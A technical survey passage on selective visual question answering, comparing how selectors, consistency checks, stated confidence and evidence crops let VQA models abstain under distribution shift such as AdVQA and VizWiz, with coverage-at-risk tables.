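Dancette and colleagues designed Learning from Your Peers (LYP) to get realistic labels for the whole training set. It has five steps:

1. Divide the training data D into N parts, D₁ to D_N, so that no image appears in two parts. Dancette and colleagues used ten parts and about 530,000 questions.
2. For each part Dₙ, train a VQA model fₙ, called a peer, on all the other parts.
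3. Have each peer answer the questions in the part it has not seen, and record the VQA accuracy of each answer, ξ(x) = Acc(fₙ(x)).
4. Train the final VQA model on all of D and freeze it.
5. Train a selector that reads the final model's representations and predicts ξ(x).

Suppose a training question asks for the brand of a television. The final model has learned the answer, "LG", so its own accuracy on this question is 1. A peer trained without this photograph answers "Sony", which gives the question a label of 0. The selector learns from this label to give low confidence to similar questions.

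Only the final model and its selector run at inference. Training takes longer, but perhaps not ten times longer, since with OFA-Base two peers gave 27.6% coverage at 1% risk and ten gave 27.7%. The amount of labeled data mattered more. Training the selector on 5% of the questions gave 22.6% coverage, and training it on a quarter of them gave 26.0%.

In *Appendix to Improving Selective Visual Question Answering by Learning from Your Peers*, Dancette, Whitehead and colleagues also tried training OFA-Base and its selector at the same time, using the model's own accuracy as the selector's target. Coverage fell from 26.6% to 16.0%. They suspect the selector performed poorly because its inputs and targets kept changing as the VQA model learned.

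### Results as AdVQA's share grows

The table gives coverage at 1% risk for OFA-Large, averaged over five runs. In the "held-out" column, the model trained on the VQAv2 training set and the selector on the 86,000 held-out questions. In the other columns, the model trained on both sets of questions.

| Share from AdVQA | MaxProb | Selector, held-out questions | Selector, model's own training questions | Selector, LYP |
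|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 16.31% | 30.86% | 31.47% | 32.92% |
| 10% | 1.30% | 23.53% | 22.68% | 25.38% |
| 33% | 0.13% | 9.18% | 6.58% | 9.44% |
| 50% | 0.12% | 5.56% | 1.00% | 3.51% |
| 67% | 0.08% | 3.03% | 0.46% | 0.08% |

LYP doubles MaxProb's coverage on VQAv2. When 10% of the questions come from AdVQA, it raises coverage from almost nothing to a quarter. Most of these gains come from using a selector at all, since LYP's coverage is about two points higher than that of a selector trained on held-out questions.

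The held-out selector does better once at least half of the questions come from AdVQA. The last row exaggerates its lead, because 3.03% of that mixture is about 230 questions and 0.08% is about six, so a single confident error can produce a figure like 0.08%. At 5% risk, the gap is smaller, with coverage of 11.2% for the held-out selector and 10.3% for LYP. Neither selector is consistently better on the other models. When half the questions come from AdVQA, LYP does worse than the held-out selector for CLIP-ViL (3.4% against 4.2%) but better for OFA-Base (4.0% against 3.2%).

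One likely weakness of LYP is that its labels and inputs come from different models. The labels record the peers' mistakes, while the inputs are the final model's representations of questions it was trained on. Its representations of new questions may differ, and the selector is not trained on any of them. Training the selector on held-out questions avoids this problem.

As a compromise, Dancette and colleagues trained the VQA model only on the VQAv2 training set, used peers to label the training questions, and labeled the held-out questions with the model's own accuracy. For OFA-Large, this gave the best coverage of any method with 33% AdVQA (11.2%), but it fell behind the held-out selector at 50% (5.1%) and 67% (1.9%). When they chose thresholds on VQAv2 and deducted 100 points per wrong answer, the compromise scored higher than LYP and the held-out selector on every mixture, but its score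 was negative on mixtures with at least 33% AdVQA.

The selector worked better on VizWiz than on AdVQA. When half the questions came from VizWiz, OFA-Base's coverage at 1% risk rose from zero with MaxProb to 9.3% with a held-out selector and 11.8% with LYP. Both selectors' figures are about three times those when half the questions came from AdVQA, although the model answered fewer of the VizWiz questions correctly.

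### Why OFA's own confidence collapses

Adding AdVQA questions changed OFA-Large's confidence ranking much less than MaxProb's fall in coverage at 1% risk, from 16.31% to 1.30%, suggests. When Dancette and colleagues kept the threshold that gave 1% risk on VQAv2, the model answered 13.9% of the mixture with 10% AdVQA, at a risk of 1.57%. That is about 110 errors in 7,000 answers, when the limit allows 70. About 40 extra errors among 50,000 questions were enough to push the risk curve above 1% at almost every level of coverage.

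LYP's selector, with its own threshold from VQAv2, answered 30.2% of questions at a risk of 1.47%. The selector therefore roughly doubles coverage at nearly equal risk, as it does on VQAv2 alone. The twentyfold difference in coverage at exactly 1% risk comes from where that limit crosses the two risk-coverage curves.

OFA's MaxProb was also an unusually weak baseline. Wieczorek and colleagues found that BEiT-3, a larger model that is only slightly more accurate than OFA-Large on VQAv2, reached 25.4% coverage with MaxProb alone when 10% of the questions came from AdVQA. OFA-Large with LYP reached the same coverage, but fell behind BEiT-3 at every higher share of AdVQA questions.

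The models' outputs may explain part of this. BEiT-3's sigmoid outputs are trained to predict VQA accuracy, which is below 1 when annotators disagree. OFA's confidence is a product of token probabilities, which training pushes towards 1 for the annotated answer. Many of OFA's answers could have confidences so close to 1 that their order is a poor guide to which are correct. CLIP-ViL, which applies a softmax to its scores at test time, also fell, from 5.0% to zero.

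But token probabilities do not always work this badly, since Qwen2-VL reaches 42.6% coverage on VQAv2 with the same product. Another possible cause is the choice of checkpoint. Wieczorek and colleagues kept the one with the best coverage at low risk, which would favor BEiT-3 if OFA's checkpoints were chosen by a different rule. Adding the 86,000 questions to OFA-Large's training data made it slightly more accurate but lowered MaxProb's coverage from 20.6% to 16.3% on VQAv2, and from 4.8% to 1.3% with 10% AdVQA. Choosing OFA's checkpoints by low-risk coverage would be a simple way to test how much of the loss of coverage is avoidable.

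### Detecting unfamiliar questions

Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020) argue in *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift* that abstaining on every unfamiliar question is too cautious, because models answer a fair share of them correctly. OFA-Large, for example, gets about 48% of AdVQA right, so a system that detected AdVQA questions and abstained on all of them would lose those correct answers, even if most of its errors came from AdVQA.

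At 1% risk, however, a perfect detector of AdVQA questions would let the model answer many more questions. OFA-Large with LYP can answer 32.9% of VQAv2 questions within that limit. If it abstained on every AdVQA question and handled VQAv2 questions as before, it would answer about 16.5% of a half-and-half mixture, compared with the actual 3.5%. With 67% AdVQA, it would answer 11% instead of 0.1%.

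Real detectors fall far short of this. Dancette and colleagues gave the selector an extra input measuring how far each question and image lay from the training data. One version used the distance to the nearest training examples. Another, called SSD, grouped the training examples into clusters and used the Mahalanobis distance to them. With 10% AdVQA, coverage at 1% risk was 19.1% without the extra input, 19.9% with nearest neighbors and 19.0% with SSD. Varying the number of neighbors or clusters from 1 to 1,000 brought no significant improvement.

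Shi and Lee (2024), in *Benchmarking Out-of-Distribution Detection in Visual Question Answering*, help explain why. They mixed VQAv2 questions with questions from other datasets and measured how well 28 combinations of model and method could tell the two apart. The table gives the AUROC for three of them:

| Other dataset | What is unfamiliar | Answer confidence | Question generator | Attention |
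|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVR | computer-drawn shapes, generated questions | 0.67 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| VizWiz | photographs and questions from blind people | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.95 |
| GQA | generated questions about familiar photographs | 0.58 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| QRPE | familiar questions about things not in the picture | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.65 |

Answer confidence is MaxProb from X-VLM, a model fine-tuned on VQAv2. The question generator is a network trained to write VQAv2 questions from images. Its score for a question is the geometric mean of the probabilities it gives to the words:

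score = [ Πᵢ P(wordᵢ | earlier words, image) ]^(1/L),

where L is the number of words. The attention score takes the largest weight in each of X-VLM's attention distributions and averages them. It tends to be high when a question names objects that are easy to see.

Both alternatives clearly beat answer confidence on CLEVR and GQA, where a program generated the questions. On VizWiz, only the attention score does. On QRPE, where only the combination of image and question is new, answer confidence beats them both. Shi and Lee did not test AdVQA, but it is probably one of the harder cases, because its photographs are familiar and its question writers had much the same instructions as VQAv2's. A language model that read only the question scored 0.61 on another set of questions, which people wrote in the same way about cartoon scenes.

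Their examples also show that detecting unfamiliar questions and deciding when to abstain need different signals. X-VLM had low confidence on familiar but difficult questions, such as those about heights or the time on a clock. Confidence is therefore a poor detector of unfamiliar questions, but a system meant to avoid mistakes should still abstain on many of these difficult ones.

### Training on other shifted questions

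A developer who cannot get the shifted questions that users will ask may have shifted questions of another kind, which have helped in text-only question answering. Kamath and colleagues fine-tuned the language model BERT on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, then trained a calibrator, which does the same job as a selector, to predict whether BERT's answer was right. The calibrator was a random forest (a vote among many decision trees) with seven inputs: the length of the passage, the length of the answer, and BERT's five highest probabilities.

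The test was half SQuAD and half a dataset that neither BERT nor the calibrator had seen. Averaged over 20 combinations of datasets, coverage at 20% risk was:

- 48.2% with MaxProb
- 53.7% with a calibrator trained only on SQuAD
- 56.1% with a calibrator trained half on SQuAD and half on a different shifted dataset.

Adding the same shifted data to BERT's training and using MaxProb gave 51.8%, so the data was more useful for training the calibrator than for training BERT. Averaging BERT's predictions over 30 dropout passes, with no calibrator, gave 57.5%, slightly better than all of these, but took 30 times as much computation.

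Dancette and colleagues tried the same idea with OFA-Base. They added the training sets of OK-VQA and VizWiz to the selector's held-out VQAv2 questions and tested on mixtures with AdVQA. Coverage at 1% risk fell slightly, from 19.0% to 18.5% when AdVQA made up 10% of the test mixture and from 2.7% to 2.6% when it made up 50%. With OK-VQA alone, which resembles AdVQA more closely, coverage was 18.4% and 1.7%.

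The two experiments disagree less than they seem to, because Kamath and colleagues measured coverage at 20% and 10% risk. At 10% risk, adding OK-VQA raised OFA-Base's coverage from 59.0% to 59.8% on the mixture with 10% AdVQA, still far less than the gain of almost three points that Kamath and colleagues found.

The kind of mistake probably matters more. In Khan and Fu's results, models tend to be unsure on OK-VQA but confidently wrong on AdVQA, so a selector trained on OK-VQA is trained on few of the confident mistakes it must catch. Whitehead and colleagues point to a similar limit in text, where the calibrator did not carry over to unanswerable questions from a familiar source. The selectors also differ in their inputs. Seven simple numbers can mean much the same thing in any dataset, while a selector that takes thousands of internal values as input may learn cues that work only for VizWiz,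 such as blur.

A better test would use adversarial questions from another source for training and keep AdVQA for testing. The training questions could come from Adversarial VQA, for which people also tried to write questions that fooled a model.

### Selectors on stronger and compressed models

Wieczorek and colleagues compared their variational models with a selector on VQAv2. For the larger BEiT-3, ordinary fine-tuning plus a selector reached 39.5% coverage at 1% risk with an ECE of 0.011, while variational fine-tuning reached 37.1% coverage with an ECE of 0.018. The selector also avoids the variational model's 64 passes per question, but it needs its own labeled questions and a second round of training.

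The comparison is not quite even, because the BEiT-3 model has an accuracy of 79.5% with a selector and 78.6% without one. A selector cannot change a frozen model's answers, so the two results must come from different training runs or checkpoints, and that difference may explain part of the coverage gain. Wieczorek and colleagues give no selector results for AdVQA, where the comparison would be most useful. They suggest combining the two methods.

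Kurz, Wieczorek and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Impact of Post-Training Quantization on Reliable VQA with Multimodal LLMs*, tested selectors on two larger generators, Qwen2-VL (7 billion parameters) and Idefics3 (8 billion). They mainly studied quantization, which saves memory by rounding a model's weights to fewer possible values. Going from 16 bits per weight to 4 cuts memory by about 75%. They compared HQQ, which chooses the rounding from the weights alone, with MBQ, which also runs 128 example inputs through the model to find which rounding errors matter most for images and text.

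This table gives coverage at 1% risk on VQAv2:

| Precision | Qwen2-VL, MaxProb | Qwen2-VL, selector | Idefics3, MaxProb | Idefics3, selector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | 42.6% | 46.4% | 23.6% | 36.3% |
| 4 bits, MBQ | 41.1% | 45.4% | 18.0% | 32.9% |
| 3 bits, MBQ | 37.7% | 40.8% | 7.2% | 19.7% |
| 3 bits, HQQ | 21.2% | 37.1% | 0.1% | 7.0% |

Compressed to 3 bits with HQQ, Qwen2-VL lost only 2.9 points of accuracy, but MaxProb's coverage halved. A developer who checked only accuracy would miss this drop in coverage. The selector recovered most of the lost coverage for Qwen2-VL but little of it for Idefics3, whose accuracy had also fallen from 79.3% to 64.0%. At 4 bits with MBQ, both models could answer more questions with a selector than their uncompressed versions could with MaxProb.

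Kurz and colleagues write that the selector consistently lowered ECE, but for Qwen2-VL at 8 bits with HQQ, they report a higher ECE with the selector (0.043) than without it (0.035).

They then moved the test questions gradually from VQAv2 to AdVQA and on to VizWiz. Coverage fell at every precision, roughly in proportion to how much each compressed model had already lost on VQAv2. The selector raised coverage as the questions shifted, which delayed the collapse under severe shift but did not prevent it. Its scores stayed closely correlated with the model's probabilities, so the researchers infer that it corrects distorted confidence rather than finding an independent sign of error. Some correlation is inevitable, since the answer's probability is one of the selector's inputs.

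Across these studies, the strongest models gained least from a selector trained on held-out VQAv2 questions:

| Model | MaxProb | Selector | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-ViL | 6.8% | 15.7% | 8.8 |
| OFA-Large | 20.6% | 30.9% | 10.3 |
| Idefics3 | 23.6% | 36.3% | 12.7 |
| BEiT-3, larger | 32.2% | 39.5% | 7.4 |
| Qwen2-VL | 42.6% | 46.4% | 3.8 |

Whitehead and colleagues had seen the opposite among their four models, where the most accurate, CLIP-ViL, also gained the most. Qwen2-VL's gain is probably small because its own probabilities already contain most of the information a small selector can extract. It had room to gain more, since perfect abstention would let it answer about 80% of the questions. Five models, trained in different ways, are too few to establish a rule, so this pattern still needs checking.

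### Reading the answer token by token

The selectors described so far compress the question and answer into a few vectors. That suits one-word answers, but a longer answer may be wrong because of a single word. *HARMONY* (Mushtaq, Fabian et al., 2025) replaces the two-layer network with VisualBERT, which has 113 million parameters and processes a whole sequence. For both the question and the answer, VisualBERT takes in the text and the VQA model's hidden states (its internal vectors for each token). It also takes in the probability of each answer token, and it learns to predict whether the answer is right.

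On A-OKVQA, whose questions need common sense and outside knowledge, HARMONY raised the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA's coverage at 10% risk to 60.6%, compared with 43.8% for a two-layer selector and 50.7% for LARS, a transformer that relies on token probabilities. On VizWiz, HARMONY's gain over the two-layer selector depended on the model. With the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA, HARMONY reached 20.2% and the two-layer selector 11.9%, but with InstructBLIP both reached 9.2%.

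The text of the question and answer was of little use alone, giving an AUROC of 0.59 for the larger LLaVA. Adding probabilities raised this to 0.80, adding hidden states instead raised it to 0.81, and adding both raised it to 0.84. Probabilities and hidden states therefore share much of their information, but each adds some that the other lacks. For the smaller LLaVA, hidden states from the middle of the network worked better than those from the last layer (AUROC 0.84 against 0.81).

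Mushtaq and colleagues tested HARMONY under shift by training it on A-OKVQA and replacing a growing share of the test questions with ones from OK-VQA. AUROC fell for every method, but HARMONY's remained the highest. The shift is mild, since questions in both datasets require outside knowledge. They report no results on AdVQA or at 1% risk.

HARMONY needed about 2,000 labeled questions to match a simple average of the token probabilities, and about 6,000 to beat the other trained methods. Like the other selectors here, it needs the model's hidden states, which the developers of closed models do not share.

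## Judging answers without access to the model's internals

Many commercial models return only text, so the selectors described so far don't work on them. OpenAI, for example, no longer offers token probabilities for its GPT-5 models, as Rodriguez and Rohrbach note in *SIEVES* (2026). Khan and Fu add that customers usually can't retrain such a model and that providers often forbid training on its outputs. Users can still ask the model more questions, ask how sure it is, ask for its evidence, or check its answer with another model.

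### Questions that should have the same answer

Khan and Fu estimate confidence from the model's answers to further questions about the same image:

1. Ask the model the original question and record its answer.
2. Give the image and the answer to a small question generator, which writes a new question that the answer should fit.
3. Ask the model the new question.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 up to five times. The confidence is the share of new questions that receive the original answer.

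The generator is a version of BLIP trained on the VQAv2 training set to write a question from an image and an answer. It has about 200 million parameters, but its questions also helped identify mistakes by a BLIP-2 model built on an 11-billion-parameter language model.

Khan and Fu call the new questions rephrasings, although the generator produces them without access to the original question. For a picture of surfers and the answer "1", it produced "how many people are in the water?" but also "what is white on the ground?". The method therefore tests whether the model links the answer to the picture, as well as whether it interpreted the question correctly. This is a weakness for counting questions, which are common in AdVQA, because the same number can answer several questions about one picture.

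Answers with more agreement were more often right on all three datasets, but the link was weakest on AdVQA. This table shows BLIP's coverage when its own probabilities rank the answers, first for all questions and then for only those on which all five new answers agreed with the original:

| Test set | Risk limit | All questions | Questions with full agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| VQAv2 | 1% | 55% | 70% |
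| OK-VQA | 20% | 25% | 44% |
| AdVQA | 20% | 1% | 1% |
| AdVQA | 30% | 9% | 4% |
| AdVQA | 40% | 51% | 53% |

The last column is a share of the questions with full agreement, not of the whole dataset. On OK-VQA, about 40% of questions had full agreement, so 44% of them is about 18% of the dataset. BLIP could answer 25% within the same limit without the extra questions. A system could use both signals, for example by accepting a lower probability when the answers agree, but the published results don't show how much that would help.

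A customer who receives only text can use agreement but not probabilities. If BLIP answered only when all five new answers agreed, its error rate would be 8% to 9% on VQAv2, 40% to 45% on OK-VQA and 50% to 55% on AdVQA, compared with 16%, 52% and 57% if it answered every question. Five new questions give only six possible confidence values, and no threshold is stricter than full agreement, so an operator with a 5% risk limit would have to abstain on every question, even on VQAv2.

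### Why a model can be consistently wrong

A model's answers can agree across different wordings of a question and still be wrong. For example, a model that mistakes every unfamiliar television logo for Samsung's will answer "Samsung" to every wording. Khan and Fu's generator may make this problem worse on AdVQA because it learned to write questions like those in VQAv2. If a model misunderstood an unusual question, its answer to a more ordinary question about the same picture might not reveal the mistake.

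*FESTA* (Bhattacharya, Kulkarni and Ganapathy, 2025) also uses questions whose answer should change. If a model answers "yes" to "Is the cat to the left of the car?", it should give the same answer to equivalent inputs, such as a reworded question or a slightly blurred picture. It should give a different answer to complementary inputs, such as "Is the cat to the right of the car?". Complementary inputs can detect a model that answers "yes" to everything, which equivalent inputs alone would miss.

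The uncertainty score is

U = −log q_same − log q_change,

where q_same is the probability that the model repeats its answer on equivalent inputs and q_change is the probability that it changes its answer on complementary ones. Each term measures the distance (the KL divergence) from an ideal model that always responds as it should. A model that always repeats its answer on equivalent inputs but changes it on only a tenth of the complementary ones scores 0 + 2.30 = 2.30. If it responds correctly to 90% of each kind, it scores 0.11 + 0.11, or about 0.21. A method based only on agreement would trust the first answer more.

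Bhattacharya and colleagues tested five open models on two sets of two-choice questions about where objects are. The table gives the average AUROC:

| Source of confidence | BLINK | VSR |
|---|---|---|
| FESTA | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Agreement across rephrased questions | 0.69 | 0.59 |
| Entropy of repeated answers | 0.68 | 0.58 |
| Confidence stated by the model | 0.58 | 0.53 |

The gains are large, but the test sets have only 143 and 100 questions. Qwen2.5-VL answered 95% of the VSR questions correctly, so its AUROC of 0.92 there depends on about five mistakes.

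FESTA is hard to apply to most of AdVQA because it requires changing a question so that the right answer must be different. "Left of" can be replaced with "right of", but it is unclear how to change "What is written on the side of the boat?" in this way. Bhattacharya and colleagues limited the method to multiple-choice questions and used some human supervision to prepare the inputs. It might work for AdVQA's yes/no questions, but they did not test it on them.

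### Asking for a confidence

Asking the model to state its confidence is much simpler, but in the FESTA experiments this worked little better than chance. Rodriguez and Rohrbach had another vision-language model, with no training for the task, read the question and the answer, then give a confidence from 0 to 100. They applied this to answers from Pixel-Reasoner, an open model trained to zoom in on images, and from the commercial models o3 and Gemini-3-Pro.

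With these numbers, none of the three models achieved any coverage at 10% risk on AdVQA. Their AURCs were 40.7%, 24.9% and 17.0%. Answering in random order would give AURCs close to the models' overall error rates of 41.9%, 27.6% and 18.6%.

Tied scores seem to be part of the problem. For o3, coverage was zero at 20% risk and 92.4% at 25%, which suggests that about nine in ten answers shared the highest score, so even the strictest threshold accepted all of them. A finer score is the probability the second model assigns to "yes" when judging whether the answer is right. Using this score raised o3's coverage at 20% risk to 38.0%, but it did not improve the ranking of Gemini-3-Pro's answers.

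Training can teach a model to state more useful numbers. *Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning* (2026), also by Rodriguez and Rohrbach, rewards a model for right answers and for the confidence c that it states. One part of the reward is

1 − (y − c)²,

where y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A stated confidence of 0.9 earns 0.99 if the answer is right and 0.19 if it is wrong. On average, the model earns most by stating its true chance of being right. Another part rewards coverage at chosen risk limits, which depends on how confidences compare across questions. With the coverage reward in place, removing the formula above made little difference or even helped.

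Rodriguez and Rohrbach write that researchers have applied this kind of training only to text. It also requires access to the answering model's weights, so customers of a closed model can't use it.

### Image crops as evidence

SIEVES, short for Selective Prediction through Visual Evidence Scoring, has the answering model crop the part of the image that supports its answer. A selector then scores the answer using the question, the image, the crops and the written reasoning. The selector doesn't need access to the answering model's internals, so it can be used with any model that can zoom in.

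The selector is Gemma-3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters, which Rodriguez and Rohrbach fine-tuned to predict three things:

- **Correctness:** whether the answer is right.
- **Localization:** whether the crops contain the objects that the question is about.
- **Coherence:** whether the final reasoning and answer fit what a crop shows.

The localization labels come from boxes drawn around the relevant objects. If Bᵢ is the box around object i and Cⱼ is crop j, the score is

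(1/N) Σᵢ maxⱼ [ area(Bᵢ ∩ Cⱼ) / area(Bᵢ) ],

the average share of each object that its best crop contains. The label is 1 if this reaches 0.75. A crop that contains 80% of a small sign therefore passes, even if the sign fills only a fiftieth of the crop. Qwen2.5-VL supplied the coherence labels, which are always 0 when localization fails. In a sample of 200, human labels matched 92% of them.

Training minimizes

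L = 0.6 BCE(c_corr, y) + 0.3 BCE(c_loc, g_loc) + 0.1 BCE(c_coh, g_coh),

where each c is a prediction, y and the two g's are the labels, and BCE (binary cross-entropy) is the loss that VQA classifiers with sigmoids use for each possible answer. The final confidence combines the three predictions with the same weights. An answer with scores of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1 gets 0.61, while one with 0.8, 0.9 and 0.9 gets 0.84. The first looks slightly more likely to be right, but the selector ranks the second higher because its evidence is better. The result is useful for ranking answers, but it is not an estimate of the chance that an answer is right.

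All the training answers came from Pixel-Reasoner, which answered each question five times. About 7,300 questions concerned high-resolution photographs and 13,251 concerned financial documents. None of the questions came from AdVQA or VQAv2.

For comparison, Rodriguez and Rohrbach trained the same Gemma model to predict only correctness, using answers with crops for one version and answers without them for another. Each version runs once per answer, like SIEVES, so it needs almost exactly the same computation.

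### Results on AdVQA

The table shows accuracy and coverage on AdVQA's 10,000 validation questions. "Plain selector" means the one that predicts only correctness.

| Answering model | Confidence | Accuracy | C@1% | C@5% | C@10% | C@20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel-Reasoner | plain selector, no crops | 54.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.0% |
| Pixel-Reasoner | plain selector, crops | 58.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 3.0% |
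| Pixel-Reasoner | SIEVES | 58.1% | 0.0% | 1.3% | 2.8% | 7.5% |
| o3 | plain selector, no crops | 68.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 7.6% |
| o3 | plain selector, crops | 72.4% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 3.8% | 30.1% |
| o3 | SIEVES | 72.4% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 8.2% | 43.6% |
| Gemini-3-Pro | plain selector, no crops | 80.3% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 15.0% | 100% |
| Gemini-3-Pro | plain selector, crops | 81.4% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 32.5% | 100% |
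| Gemini-3-Pro | SIEVES | 81.4% | 0.1% | 6.1% | 33.3% | 100% |

Accuracy on AdVQA has risen substantially. PaliGemma scored 49.8% after fine-tuning on VQAv2, and people score 88.5%. These comparisons are approximate because Rodriguez and Rohrbach accept only the most common human answer, though they use a language model to check whether a differently worded answer means the same thing. Both commercial models have successors that may score higher.

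Coverage at strict risk limits has improved much less. At 1% risk, Gemini-3-Pro could answer only about ten of the 10,000 questions, whereas perfect abstention would let it answer about 82% of them. The scoring may explain some of this gap, because when annotators disagree, for example about how many people are in a room, any answer but the most common one counts as completely wrong. If more than 1% of the answers that deserve high confidence are marked wrong in this way, even an excellent selector will struggle to reach 1% risk. Checking Gemini-3-Pro's most confident mistakes by hand would show how often this happens.

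The table also combines several versions of each selector, because Rodriguez and Rohrbach used held-out questions about photographs to choose a separate training checkpoint for each risk limit. That suits an operator with one fixed limit, but a single checkpoint may not achieve all the results in a row.

### What the crops add and what the scoring adds

At 10% risk, giving the plain selector crops raised Gemini-3-Pro's coverage by 17.5 points, and SIEVES's evidence scoring added only 0.8 more. For o3, crops added 3.8 points and evidence scoring added 4.4. For Pixel-Reasoner, almost all of the small gain came from evidence scoring. At 5% risk, evidence scoring also accounted for all of Gemini-3-Pro's gain, from 0.1% to 6.1%. That higher coverage amounts to about 610 answers, 30 of them wrong, in a single run, so a few additional high-confidence mistakes could change the result considerably.

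Only part of the gain from crops comes from better evidence, because asking a model to zoom in also changes its answers, and accuracy rose by 1.1 to 4.4 points. Researchers could separate the two effects by keeping the answers given with crops but hiding the crops from the selector.

AdVQA's photographs are small, about 640 by 480 pixels, and many of its questions do not require zooming. Rodriguez and Rohrbach looked separately at questions for which even the smallest crop covered more than half of the image. Averaged over the three models, coverage at 10% risk was 15.4% with SIEVES and 19.3% with the plain selector without crops, but SIEVES had higher average coverage over seven risk limits from 1% to 30% (39.8% against 35.3%). Its advantage at 10% risk on the full dataset therefore probably comes from questions about smaller details.

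The contribution of each score also depends on the answering model. This table gives coverage averaged over the same seven limits and five test sets, including AdVQA and VizWiz:

| What the selector predicts | Pixel-Reasoner | o3 | Gemini-3-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 24.1% | 35.3% | 49.5% |
| Coherence | 21.4% | 39.2% | 40.6% |
| Correctness and localization | 27.0% | 38.4% | 52.1% |
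| All three | 27.0% | 41.0% | 53.4% |

A selector trained only on coherence ranked o3's answers better than one trained on whether answers were right. Rodriguez and Rohrbach suggest that a selector can learn to rely on how one model words its confidence, which does not carry over to another model. Coherence, meaning whether an answer matches a crop of the image, should depend less on the model's style. But the coherence selector did much worse on Gemini-3-Pro's answers, so coherence is not a safe replacement for correctness as a training target.

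### Models not fine-tuned on VQAv2 alone

BLIP, as Khan and Fu used it, is close to the usual case of a model fine-tuned on VQAv2 and tested on AdVQA. Pixel-Reasoner, o3 and Gemini-3-Pro are general-purpose models with much broader training, and none was fine-tuned on VQAv2 alone. AdVQA is new to the SIEVES selector, but it may be at least as familiar to these answering models as VQAv2 is.

The results therefore can't show how much reliability a model loses when it moves from VQAv2 to AdVQA. They also can't rule out that a commercial model was trained on AdVQA's public answers. These coverages also aren't comparable with those for OFA or BEiT-3, because those models answered mixtures that included VQAv2 questions and earned partial credit when annotators disagreed.

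VizWiz is harder than AdVQA for these models, although the reverse held for OFA-Base, which could answer more questions at 5% risk when half came from VizWiz than when half came from AdVQA. With SIEVES, Gemini-3-Pro could answer every AdVQA question at 20% risk but only 8.1% of VizWiz questions. Much of this difference comes from the scoring, since 32% of the VizWiz questions have no answer in the picture and Rodriguez and Rohrbach count any response to them as wrong.

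### Searching for more evidence before abstaining

A model can be unsure of its answer but sure of facts that support it. Srinivasan, Hessel and colleagues (2024), in *Selective "Selective Prediction"*, describe a picture of a tiled floor for which BLIP-2 answered with low confidence that the tiles had two colors. Asked what the colors were, it answered "red and white" with high confidence. Their method, ReCoVERR, looks for such facts before the system abstains:

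1. If the model's confidence is below the threshold, turn the question and answer into a statement, such as "The floor has two tile colors."
2. Gather descriptions of the image from an object detector and a captioning model.
3. Have a language model write ten related questions, and put them to the answering model.
4. Keep an answer only if the model's confidence in it is at least 1 − r, where r is the risk limit.
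5. Count a fact as relevant if the statement's probability changes by at least 0.2 depending on whether the fact is true or false.
6. Accept the original answer if the relevant facts together give the statement a probability of at least 0.9. Otherwise, return to step 3, and abstain after ten rounds.

On A-OKVQA, with a risk limit of 20%, ReCoVERR raised coverage for three models. The last column, calculated from the published figures, gives the error rate on the answers that ReCoVERR added:

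| Model | Coverage before and after | Risk before and after | Risk on added answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 | 21.9%, 36.7% | 11.9%, 16.1% | 22% |
| InstructBLIP | 56.6%, 65.0% | 17.5%, 18.6% | 26% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 59.3%, 72.7% | 16.5%, 19.5% | 33% |

Total risk stayed below 20% only because the original thresholds had kept it somewhat under that limit. Lowering those thresholds would also have raised coverage, so a fair test would compare the two approaches at equal risk. ReCoVERR exceeded a 10% risk limit for all three models. It also exceeded a 20% limit on OK-VQA when Srinivasan and colleagues kept the settings from A-OKVQA, with a risk of 25.7% for BLIP-2 and 22.8% for InstructBLIP.

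ReCoVERR depends on calibrated confidence to decide which facts to keep. When Srinivasan and colleagues lowered the required confidence from 0.8 to 0.5, BLIP-2's risk rose from 16.1% to 28.4%. They took confidence values from the models' own probabilities, so using the method with a closed model requires another source for those values.

Rodriguez and Rohrbach tried ReCoVERR's approach on AdVQA, with Gemma supplying the confidence and Pixel-Reasoner answering the extra questions. The extra questions lowered average coverage over the seven limits from 3.4% to 0.4%, compared with 9.3% for SIEVES. They left out the object detector and captions, which had produced almost all of BLIP-2's coverage gain at the 10% limit in the original experiments. They also used the results to rank all answers, while ReCoVERR was designed to recover those below a threshold. The result is therefore weak evidence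 against the original method, but it shows that extra questions alone can make the ranking worse. If the model misreads a sign, it may repeat the mistake when asked about the sign again.

### Comparing an answer with similar pictures

A separate model can be used to judge the answer, since it might not share the answering model's mistakes. *Leveraging Data to Say No* (Sarkar, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses SigLIP, which, like CLIP, turns images and texts into vectors that lie close together when they match. The cosine similarity between the vectors for the image and the proposed text gives a simple confidence score, but Sarkar and colleagues found it unreliable because the similarity of matching pairs can vary considerably with the subject.

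Their method first retrieves captioned pictures similar to the one in question and averages the vectors of their captions, giving more weight to closer matches. It then compares this average a with the proposed text t and with altered versions of that text:

s = exp(cos(a, t) / τ) / Σₖ exp(cos(a, tₖ) / τ).

The sum runs over the proposed text and its alternatives, and τ sets how sharply the score responds to differences in similarity. With τ = 0.05, similarities of 0.30 for the proposed text and 0.25 and 0.20 for two alternatives give a score of 0.67. Lowering all three similarities by 0.10 leaves the score unchanged, because it depends on the differences between them, not on whether similarities for that subject are generally high.

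For captions of COCO photographs, the method lowered AURC from 0.136 to 0.109. It also improved selective prediction for image-caption matching and image classification. Sarkar and colleagues did not test it on visual question answering.

To use the method on AdVQA, someone could turn each answer into a statement, such as "The television is an LG," and use other brands as alternatives. This probably would not work well, because captions of similar living rooms rarely name the television's brand, and averaging them removes details specific to this picture. The method seems better suited to questions about the general scene.

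### What each method costs

Rodriguez and Rohrbach estimate that 100 answers with crops cost $1.85 on average across their three answering models. SIEVES adds $0.007 and about half a second per question. Having an untrained model judge each answer as right or wrong adds $0.012 and takes 4.7 seconds. These estimates leave out the hidden reasoning of commercial models, so answering actually costs more and the selector's share of the total is even smaller.

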